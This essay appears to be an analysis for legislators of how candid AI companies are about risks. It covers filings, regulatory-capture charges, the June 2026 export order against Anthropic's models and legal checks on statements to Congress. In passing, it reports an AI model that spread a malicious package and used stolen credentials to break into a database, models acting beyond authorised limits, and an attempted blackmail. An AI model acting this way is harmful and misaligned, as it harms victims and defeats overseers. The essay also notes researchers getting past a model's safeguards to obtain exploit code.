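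In an amended version of the filing on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In August, members of Congress had asked whether Anthropic would continue to pursue self-improving AI before it had guardrails in place. According to Casar, that question was not answered in the reply.

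Anthropic was also less forthright in the draft bill it gave to a few congressional offices that autumn than in its public statements. Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down, but the draft did not include his ideas for doing so. According to Mowshowitz, Cimino explained that some of those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language.

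The threat of lawsuits may have made Anthropic more direct with investors, but the comparison cannot prove it. Anthropic amended the filing eleven weeks after the letter to Congress and five days after METR published its findings, so it had new evidence and was under more public pressure. Faster research may also encourage investors to buy the shares but prompt legislators to regulate.

A company faces more legal risk from leaving a danger out of a filing than from listing one that never materialises, so it has reason to warn of nearly everything that could go wrong. Legislators should therefore give little weight to a statement in a filing that AI "could" cause harm, and more to a statement that the company has already crossed a particular threshold.

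### Good reasons to withhold

Full logs of a hacking incident can be dangerous to publish because they may contain working attack methods, unfixed flaws, and stolen login details. In the Mythos 5 incident, 15 real systems installed the model's malicious package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The victims also have a claim to privacy, and some may not want customers to know that an AI broke in. Anthropic said it had notified all of them but did not name them publicly.

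A company may also need time to establish the facts. Anthropic's July account was quick and partly wrong, and the company blamed the error on its wish to disclose the incidents promptly. Legislators who demand complete answers in two weeks will sometimes get mistaken ones. But the members had also asked both companies to list what they still did not know, which a company can do early in an investigation without guessing.

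These reasons justify keeping some things from the public, but not all of them justify keeping those things from Congress, which can receive secrets in private, or from an outside evaluator working inside the company. Nor do they explain why Anthropic and OpenAI failed to say how many times their internal models had acted outside authorised limits in the past year. A total would reveal no attack method, trade secret or victim. The companies may not have known the number, since it depends on what they monitor and what counts as an incident, but in that case they could have told Congress so.

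A company can share sensitive details more easily in a private briefing, but it is then harder to hold the company to what it said. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House's cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). They may have learned more that way than Casar did from his letters. But readers can compare Anthropic's accounts of August 24 and August 31 only because the company put both in writing. If Anthropic had given the first account in a private briefing, members would have had to rely on their memories, and two members who attended the Mythos demonstration in May gave different accounts of what they saw. If the briefing had been classified, members might not have been able to point out the discrepancy between Anthropic's two accounts.

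### Omissions that exaggerate and omissions that reassure

A company has reason to leave out different facts depending on what it wants. When Chhabra asked senators for chip controls in December 2025, he left out most of the limits on what Claude had achieved for the Chinese hackers, which made the danger from China look greater. In August 2026, the members who wrote to Anthropic wanted restraints on the company's own work. Anthropic's reply left out the alignment failures it acknowledged a week later, which made the company look less dangerous.

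Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and either could have been carelessness. Anthropic has also volunteered damaging facts about itself. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this 11-month lapse in its August risk report and lowered its February assessment of its own safety. In an August 31 post, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises. Both disclosures appeared in technical documents, which a legislator who relies on letters and meetings could easily miss.

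A company can also make a danger look smaller by not measuring it. The members' letter to OpenAI describes a model that the company released in February 2026 and rated as high risk for hacking. OpenAI's policy called for specific safeguards against misalignment, but the company did not apply them, saying the model could not work independently for long periods. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of that ability. If the letter is right, OpenAI went without the safeguards because it lacked good evidence that the model had the ability.

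In June 2026, OpenAI cited early signs of self-improving AI as a reason to strengthen CAISI. But when Casar's group asked in August whether the company would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had guardrails in place, OpenAI did not address the question in its reply, according to Casar.

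## Do the companies gain from disclosing risks to legislators?

AI companies choose what to leave out of their briefings and when to warn legislators. Critics say Anthropic in particular warns about AI because it expects to profit from the laws that follow. If they are right, even accurate warnings could lead Congress to pass bad laws.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied to a post by Jack Clark. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging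 start-ups.

He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving that job, on a podcast he co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his claim that Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would get rid of competing start-ups and open models. Sacks compared a federal AI regulator to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, while China imposed no such delay.

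In November 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same charge about a particular risk disclosure. Senator Chris Murphy had called for urgent regulation after Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign. LeCun told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", and that they were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

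The argument behind the charge is serious. Tests, audits and lawyers cost a large company and a small one roughly the same amount. If they cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, based on its annualized revenue of $65 billion by August 2026, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A law that required developers to monitor users or withdraw dangerous models would in effect ban open models, because a developer can do neither once it has published the weights.

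Legislators are badly placed to notice if this is happening because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, the experts they turn to for help work for the dominant companies. It can also happen without false findings or dishonest employees. For example, Anthropic could end up with fewer competitors even if its staff believe every warning they give.

The charge of self-interest best fits Anthropic's request for chip controls. The controls cost Anthropic nothing directly. They hurt Nvidia, which loses sales, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which gives away models that compete with Claude. By contrast, Anthropic has to pay for and comply with the independent audits and disclosure laws it has asked for. LeCun's version of the charge fits the espionage report poorly, because none of the requests Anthropic based on that report would outlaw open models, although continued chip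 controls would hurt the Chinese companies that publish many of them.

Sacks and LeCun had interests of their own. LeCun's employer had built its AI strategy on open models, and Sacks has spent years investing in start-ups. These interests, like Anthropic's, are a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

### How Anthropic and its defenders reply

Amodei answered the first accusation within a week, in a statement about what he called inaccurate claims. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His praise adds little because his firm had invested in Anthropic, as he acknowledged (*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan, 2025).

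Amodei gave a better reply in August 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported, including SB 53, exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models.

These exemptions answer much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but may not last if Anthropic is right that dangerous models will need less computing power over time. Amodei said he wanted rules that allow open models while addressing their particular risks, but he did not explain how a developer could meet a safety duty for a model it no longer controls.

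Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, defended regulation even if it favours large companies. He argued that restaurant chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. He is right that a rule can be worth having even if it helps established companies. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier AI company, so we can infer little from the number of restaurants about how many AI developers would survive strict regulation.

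*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single government regulator for AI, partly because of the risk of regulatory capture, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It expects at least as much pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens as from the industry itself.

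### What researchers have found

Economists traditionally described capture as established companies seeking strict rules that keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition, in which capture occurs when industry's influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, weak rules can result from capture, and a good law doesn't count as capture just because it happens to profit a company.

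Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy against competitors, and two of those three doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

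The experts' descriptions of how companies exert influence are more useful to a legislator than the experts' predictions. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials towards certain problems and solutions. In nine, they mentioned information management, such as withholding awkward facts or publicising flattering ones. The former staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know the figures better than anyone else. Companies have the same advantage when they brief legislators on their own tests.

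Wei and colleagues warn that they did not choose their experts at random, and they collected opinions about influence rather than measuring it. Most of their interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Some of the answers are also out of date. One of the two doubters reasoned that AI companies had no market position to defend because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business, but Anthropic now has such a position.

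In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety research could help companies avoid binding rules. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, so governments can rely on voluntary promises to add safeguards at that point. Developers also call the science of testing "nascent", so governments should fund more research before they legislate. That research then makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for voluntary promises. In 2024, for instance, commenting on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

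This explains why a company might fund honest safety research and benefit politically from it. But Yew and Judge analyse what companies have written, and do not show that any legislator changed a bill as a result. They also say they are not claiming that the safety techniques fail. Amodei's statement may simply have been true, since testing was immature in 2024. Anthropic's position has also changed since then, and by June 2026 it was asking for a legal power to block models.

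The newest of the three studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), compares how much evidence different groups cited in public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers discarded very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract what each one cited. They adjusted for comment length when comparing the groups.

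| Who wrote the comment | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times as many |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many |

At least for public comments, these results give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, but found no reliable difference. Among the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis, 38 made about 55% of all the self-citations, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities, which contradicts the researchers' statement in their discussion that businesses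 most often refer to their own research. Businesses stood out only in that a larger share of their self-citations, 64%, were to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

The study counts only citations as evidence, which seriously limits its use for judging briefings. A comment consisting entirely of a company's unpublished test results would score zero. The business group also includes every kind of company, not only AI developers. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any citation influenced a regulator, and they note that industry can also seek influence through lobbying and testimony to Congress. A company that can brief committee staff in private has less need to make its case in a public comment.

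The interviews and Yew and Judge's argument both suggest that impressed or confused legislators will pass rules that are too weak, whereas Sacks expects frightened legislators to pass rules that are too strict. Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill was weaker than the company's June proposals, which fits the first account better than Sacks's.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic's case suggests that warning about AI is not a reliable way to win favours from the government. Anthropic should have benefited most if it were, but in June 2026 it became the first AI company whose newest models the government forced off the market.

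On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards to keep users from exploiting its hacking skills. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a *Financial Times* report republished by *The Irish Times*.

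Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials, though he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

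At 5:21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

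Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. According to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness and Amodei had refused. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked for changes without explaining how serious they thought the problem was.

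Members of Congress had been briefed extensively on these models but knew little about the order. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, told reporters four days later that nobody had briefed him on the reasoning behind it, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. Garbarino, who had watched the Mythos demonstration in May, said the administration was right to treat such skills as a security matter but should not deprive American defenders of the best tools.

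On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans, including Obernolte, sent the Commerce Secretary a letter with twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood that Commerce had used a power to notify one company that it needs a licence, under a rule about products that could serve foreign military intelligence. They asked what facts supported that finding, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been allowed to fix the problem first.

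On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

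The order did damage beyond Anthropic. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Investors also had reason to worry, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models worldwide, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out.

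Anthropic also came out of the dispute with closer ties to the government. It promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common standard for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. Such a standard is badly needed, since officials had just shut down a product over a flaw whose severity nobody could agree on. But four of the industry's largest companies would write the first version, and governments might use it to decide when to act. That influence is closer to the regulatory capture critics fear than anything Anthropic had obtained by issuing warnings.

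### Did Anthropic's own warnings cause the order?

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. In April it had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". EFF, a digital rights group, said Anthropic had added to public anxiety, but blamed regulators for believing the hype. Two free-market policy analysts, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, called the dispute "no surprise" but the order "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

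The *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in the official statements, social media posts and articles that AI companies and their chief executives published in 2026. Anthropic and Amodei used 5 such words in every 1,000, while OpenAI and Sam Altman used 0.6, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

The gap is large, though even Anthropic's higher rate was only 5 words in every 1,000. The count covers only public writing, not what either company told legislators in private, and it cannot show whether the warnings were true or whether any official read them. The categories are also broad, since they count the word "regulation" whether a sentence supports or opposes it. Anthropic's count may partly reflect its public dispute with the Pentagon, which lasted much of the year, over restrictions on the use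 of its models.

The timing suggests that Amazon's finding triggered the export order. Anthropic had been warning about Mythos for two months without prompting one, and the government had cleared Fable for release. The order came three days after the launch, the same day Jassy spoke to officials.

But the finding does not fully explain such an extreme response. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same thing, officials either did not know this or had other reasons to act. They may have mistaken a minor flaw for an emergency because Anthropic had told them for months how dangerous the underlying model was. In that case the warnings made the order more likely, even though they didn't trigger it.

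Hostility towards Anthropic could have had the same effect. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. In March, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its lawsuit over the "supply chain risk" label, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The administration said the export order had nothing to do with that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon.

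Commerce took no action against OpenAI's models, even though they had shown comparable abilities. OpenAI had warned less about its models, but it also had a better relationship with the administration, and Amazon's report was about Fable. Any of these differences could explain why Commerce treated the two companies differently. A legislator can safely conclude only that warning about a model did not protect Anthropic from the government and may have exposed it to more risk.

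### What the companies asked for and what they got

A single dramatic episode can mislead, so it helps to look at the main requests the companies have made since 2025.

| Request | What happened | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chip sales to China (Anthropic) | The administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and approved sales of the stronger H200 that December | Largely refused |
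| Faster use of AI by federal agencies (Anthropic) | The government approved Claude for its own use in 2025; Trump ordered agencies to stop using it in February 2026 | Granted, then turned against Anthropic |
| Faster approval of data centres and power (Anthropic) | Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres | Partly granted |
| No ten-year freeze on state AI laws (Anthropic) | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from Trump's bill | Granted |
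| California's SB 53 (Anthropic) | California enacted it in September 2025 | Granted |
| More testing by CAISI (both) | More companies agreed to voluntary tests; the bill that would require outside evaluation is still in committee | Partly granted |
| A federal law overriding state AI safety laws (OpenAI) | Congress has not passed one | Not granted so far |
| Limits on developers' liability (a trade association) | Congress has not passed any | Not granted so far |
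| A legal power to block dangerous models (Anthropic) | Two days after Anthropic published its proposal, Commerce used export law to block Anthropic's models | Turned against Anthropic |
| A faster move to post-quantum encryption (both) | US and British agencies called for the same thing | Granted |

Anthropic's clearest successes had many other supporters. Almost the whole Senate voted against the freeze on state laws, so Anthropic's opposition can hardly have decided the outcome. The Trump administration wanted to build data centres quickly regardless of what Anthropic said. Anthropic mostly lost on chip controls, the issue where it relied most on its findings about danger and stood to gain most against its competitors.

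A company that persuades officials of a danger cannot count on them to choose the remedy it prefers. Anthropic asked for a blocking power governed by a process set out in statute, with clear criteria and a basis in technical evidence. The government instead used a much cruder power that it already had.

The companies also lost control, though to a lesser degree, over the White House's own testing scheme. They may submit new models up to 30 days before release, but the White House did not plan to publish the framework for evaluating them, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt. Anthropic had wanted a transparent process.

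This record is evidence against the idea that risk disclosures have won Anthropic the laws it wants, but it doesn't rule out a failed attempt at capture. The table also omits unpublicised requests and gives small and large favours equal weight. Most importantly, it cannot show what companies gain when Congress passes no rules. Without a federal safety law, every frontier developer keeps the final say over most of its releases, the outcome that most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared.

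Warnings may also help companies attract customers, as Altman's charge of fear-based marketing implies. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026. But the growth came partly from demand for its coding tools, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, and it continued after the export order. Nobody has measured how many customers came because Mythos sounded formidable and how many came because Claude writes good code. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that Anthropic's preparations to sell shares gave it a reason to avoid another fight with the government. Attracting attention by frightening officials had therefore become riskier for the company.

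### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company can profit from a law against a real danger. A well-known example involves chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making CFCs if the science proved the chemists right, but then spent years disputing the evidence and opposing new rules.

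In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont changed its position and backed international limits on CFCs. The next year, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. In March 1988, days after an expert panel reported that ozone was also thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to phase out CFCs.

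Historians disagree about why. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while the substitutes would cost more and few companies could make them. But customers would not switch unless the law forced them to. European producers suspected something similar at the time, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) by Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to DuPont's fear that the United States would regulate alone and leave foreign competitors unregulated. DuPont had largely shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and Parson finds little support for the popular story that it had one ready to sell.

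These explanations can all be partly right. Better evidence of harm, the growing threat of American regulation and the chance to sell more profitable products each made an international treaty more attractive to DuPont.

The comparison helps Anthropic in one respect, because DuPont's commercial advantage was no reason to doubt the ozone hole. A legislator who rejected the treaty because DuPont stood to gain would have made a terrible mistake. But legislators did not have to take DuPont's word for the danger. University chemists had predicted it, and government scientists had measured it while the company was still arguing against regulation. Some warnings about AI now have comparable outside support, such as the British tests of Mythos, but others lack it, including most of the evidence about how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

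DuPont's substitutes for CFCs show that a company's preferred remedy can cause harm too. Some of the first, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs did. Others, called HFCs, did not, but they were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase out HCFCs in 1992 and to cut HFCs in 2016. They had been right to accept DuPont's support for limits on CFCs, but they still had to regulate the substitutes it sold.

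## How can a legislative office test what it is told?

A legislative office that wants to check a claim about an unreleased AI model usually has to start with what the company tells it, whereas government scientists could measure the ozone hole themselves. How much the company risks by lying depends on where it makes the statement.

### What federal law requires

| Where the company makes the statement | Does the federal false-statement law apply? | Does it count as a lobbying contact? |
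|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist's meeting with a member's aide about a bill | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| An unsworn briefing for committee staff | Only if it is part of an authorised investigation or review | Usually |
| Testimony at a hearing | On the same condition; perjury law also applies if the witness is under oath | No |
| A written answer to a request for specific information | On the same condition | No |
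| Information given to CAISI for a test | Probably | Usually not, because few of its staff are senior enough |

Under the false-statement law (section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Statements or entries generally*), a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before any branch of the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the speaker need not be under oath, that courts have convicted companies as well as people, and that a statement is material if it could influence a decision, even if it didn't.

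For Congress, however, the law covers only administrative matters (such as claims for payment and legally required submissions) and investigations or reviews conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, in line with House or Senate rules.

The law can therefore cover an unsworn staff briefing, but it probably doesn't cover most of them. A lobbyist who misleads a member's aide about a bill, for example, is not taking part in an investigation. It is less clear whether the law covers briefings for committee staff. It would cover the classified sessions that OpenAI and Anthropic held for the House Homeland Security Committee's staff in April 2026 if they were part of an authorised review, but the statute does not define "review".

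Congress left most of this gap on purpose. The House Judiciary Committee's *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996) argued that criminal penalties for everything people tell Congress would discourage them from supplying information and using their right to petition the government. The committee's bill covered only authorised investigations, but Congress added reviews to the final text, so the committee's reasoning does not establish how far the law extends beyond investigations.

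Even where the law applies, exaggeration and omission are hard to prosecute. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. To convict someone of concealing a fact, they must also prove a legal duty to disclose it. A company that answers a committee's questions accurately but doesn't volunteer an unfavorable test result probably hasn't committed a crime.

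A committee chair can strengthen the office's position by opening a formal review and telling the company in writing that the briefing is part of it. An ordinary member can ask whether the company has told CAISI the same thing. CAISI is part of the executive branch, where section 1001 covers unsworn statements as well as sworn ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*. Congress could also require developers by law to file their risk reports with a committee, which would make a deliberate lie in a report a crime under section 1001 as it stands.

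The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires the companies' quarterly reports, helps less because it doesn't make them report what they said. The U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as a communication on a client's behalf to a senior official, a member of Congress or a congressional employee about legislation, regulation or other government policy. A company has to report its spending, the subjects it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each subject, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. It does not have to name the members and aides those lobbyists met.

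The act's definition of a contact excludes testimony and anything submitted for a hearing's public record, which people can usually read. It also excludes written replies to an official's request for specific information, which nobody has to publish. Another exception covers communications that a company could not report without revealing legally protected information, and this may include some classified briefings. The company must still count the cost of such communications if they support other lobbying.

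The employee who presents the test results may not appear in the company's lobbying reports. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. The company has to include the cost of sending a model tester to Washington in its reports, but it does not have to name a tester below that threshold. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, notes that lobbyists need not keep documents to support what they report, so an office that wants a record of a briefing has to make its own.

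### State bans on misleading statements

California and New York more directly regulate what developers say about danger. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models (Mayer Brown, 2025). For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their own safety frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's amended RAISE Act contains a similar ban (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

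Neither ban is limited to published documents, so both might cover a briefing for a congressional aide. A company would probably reply that the First Amendment protects its right to petition Congress.

The bans would miss much of what companies have told legislators. They apply only to a developer's statements about its own models, so they would not cover Jack Clark's claims about DeepSeek. Both laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The texts from the California State Assembly and the New York State Senate cover models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. A claim that AI is speeding up a company's research does not clearly fit any of these categories.

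The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At its August 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. Detection is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on reporters, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

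A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* has the opposite worry, that companies will avoid the legal risk by saying nothing about catastrophes. That doesn't seem to have happened. Anthropic and OpenAI issued some of their starkest warnings in 2026, after the law took effect.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. An aide can also ask a company for its latest summary and compare it with what the company's lobbyist says.

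### What officials get when they ask

Officials who only ask companies to describe their products often learn little about how well the products work. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments use when buying AI. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

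The vendors explained fairly well what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily repeat a test or compare two products.

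The form's design partly explains this. The governments publish many of the completed forms in a searchable register, and vendors treated them as advertising. The coalition that runs the register mainly checks whether vendors have answered every question, not whether the answers are accurate. Some buyers also did not want more detail. One told the researchers that she didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

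Frontier developers publish far more test results than these vendors, most of which were small. The researchers also scored how much each vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. Their most useful finding for a legislative office may be one official's view that a vendor gave the agency a frank, imperfect answer because it trusted that the question was not a trap. If an office treats "we haven't measured that" as a scandal, developers will probably be less willing to admit it.

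For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy on behalf of a nonprofit. More legislators engaged with expert information than with a plain introduction to the nonprofit, but a story worked about as well. The experiment did not measure whether legislators believed the material. Still, the result gives companies a reason to open with a vivid case, such as Claude's attempted blackmail, and gives legislative offices a reason to ask for the figures behind it.

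Hjort and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, offered Brazilian mayors the results of real policy studies. The mayors changed their beliefs and valued large studies more than small ones, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. If legislators are similar, they will consider a test's sample size when they are given it, but may not ask whether the test resembled the situation they care about.

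### Testing one sentence

OpenAI stated in its June 2026 blueprint that today's systems show early signs of speeding up their own development. The table lists six steps an office could take to test that statement.

| What the office does | What would count as an answer | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Writes down the finding, the inference and the request separately, and asks OpenAI to confirm them | A finding specific enough to be false, such as "AI made our research 1.5 times as fast between January and June" | A repetition that the signs are visible |
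| Asks for the sample, the comparison and the test conditions | The number of projects, how long similar work took without AI, the models used, and a margin of error | The share of code that AI writes |
| Asks what OpenAI would have said if the result had gone the other way | A result that would have made it drop the sentence, or an admission that none would | "The trend is clear" |
| Asks for contrary findings | The number of internal studies, including those that found no gain | A selection of successes |
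| Puts the questions in writing | A dated reply, approved by someone who worked on the measurements, that lists what is unknown | An offer to discuss it by phone |
| Asks a rival and an outside evaluator | Their own measurements, using the same definition | A rival's paper that cites OpenAI's |

The finding is hard to write down because "early signs" could mean several things. It could mean that OpenAI's staff are using AI to write code, that they are finishing research projects sooner as a result, that OpenAI's models are therefore improving faster, or that each new model is speeding up work on the next one by more than the previous model did. Only the last claim describes a self-reinforcing process, and it could be false even if the others were true. To support it, OpenAI would need measurements from several successive models.

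OpenAI infers that AI self-improvement could become a serious danger that the government cannot yet measure. Its requests include a stronger CAISI and, later, a federal law that overrides state laws. An aide who writes the inference and the requests on separate lines can see that OpenAI could be right about the danger but wrong about state laws.

The comparison matters because a company can give an impressive figure that is true but doesn't address what the office asked. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the whole project is about 1.6 times as fast. If researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments, the gain may be even smaller.

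Staff impressions of whether an AI tool helps are a poor substitute for measurement. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how they affect speed today, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

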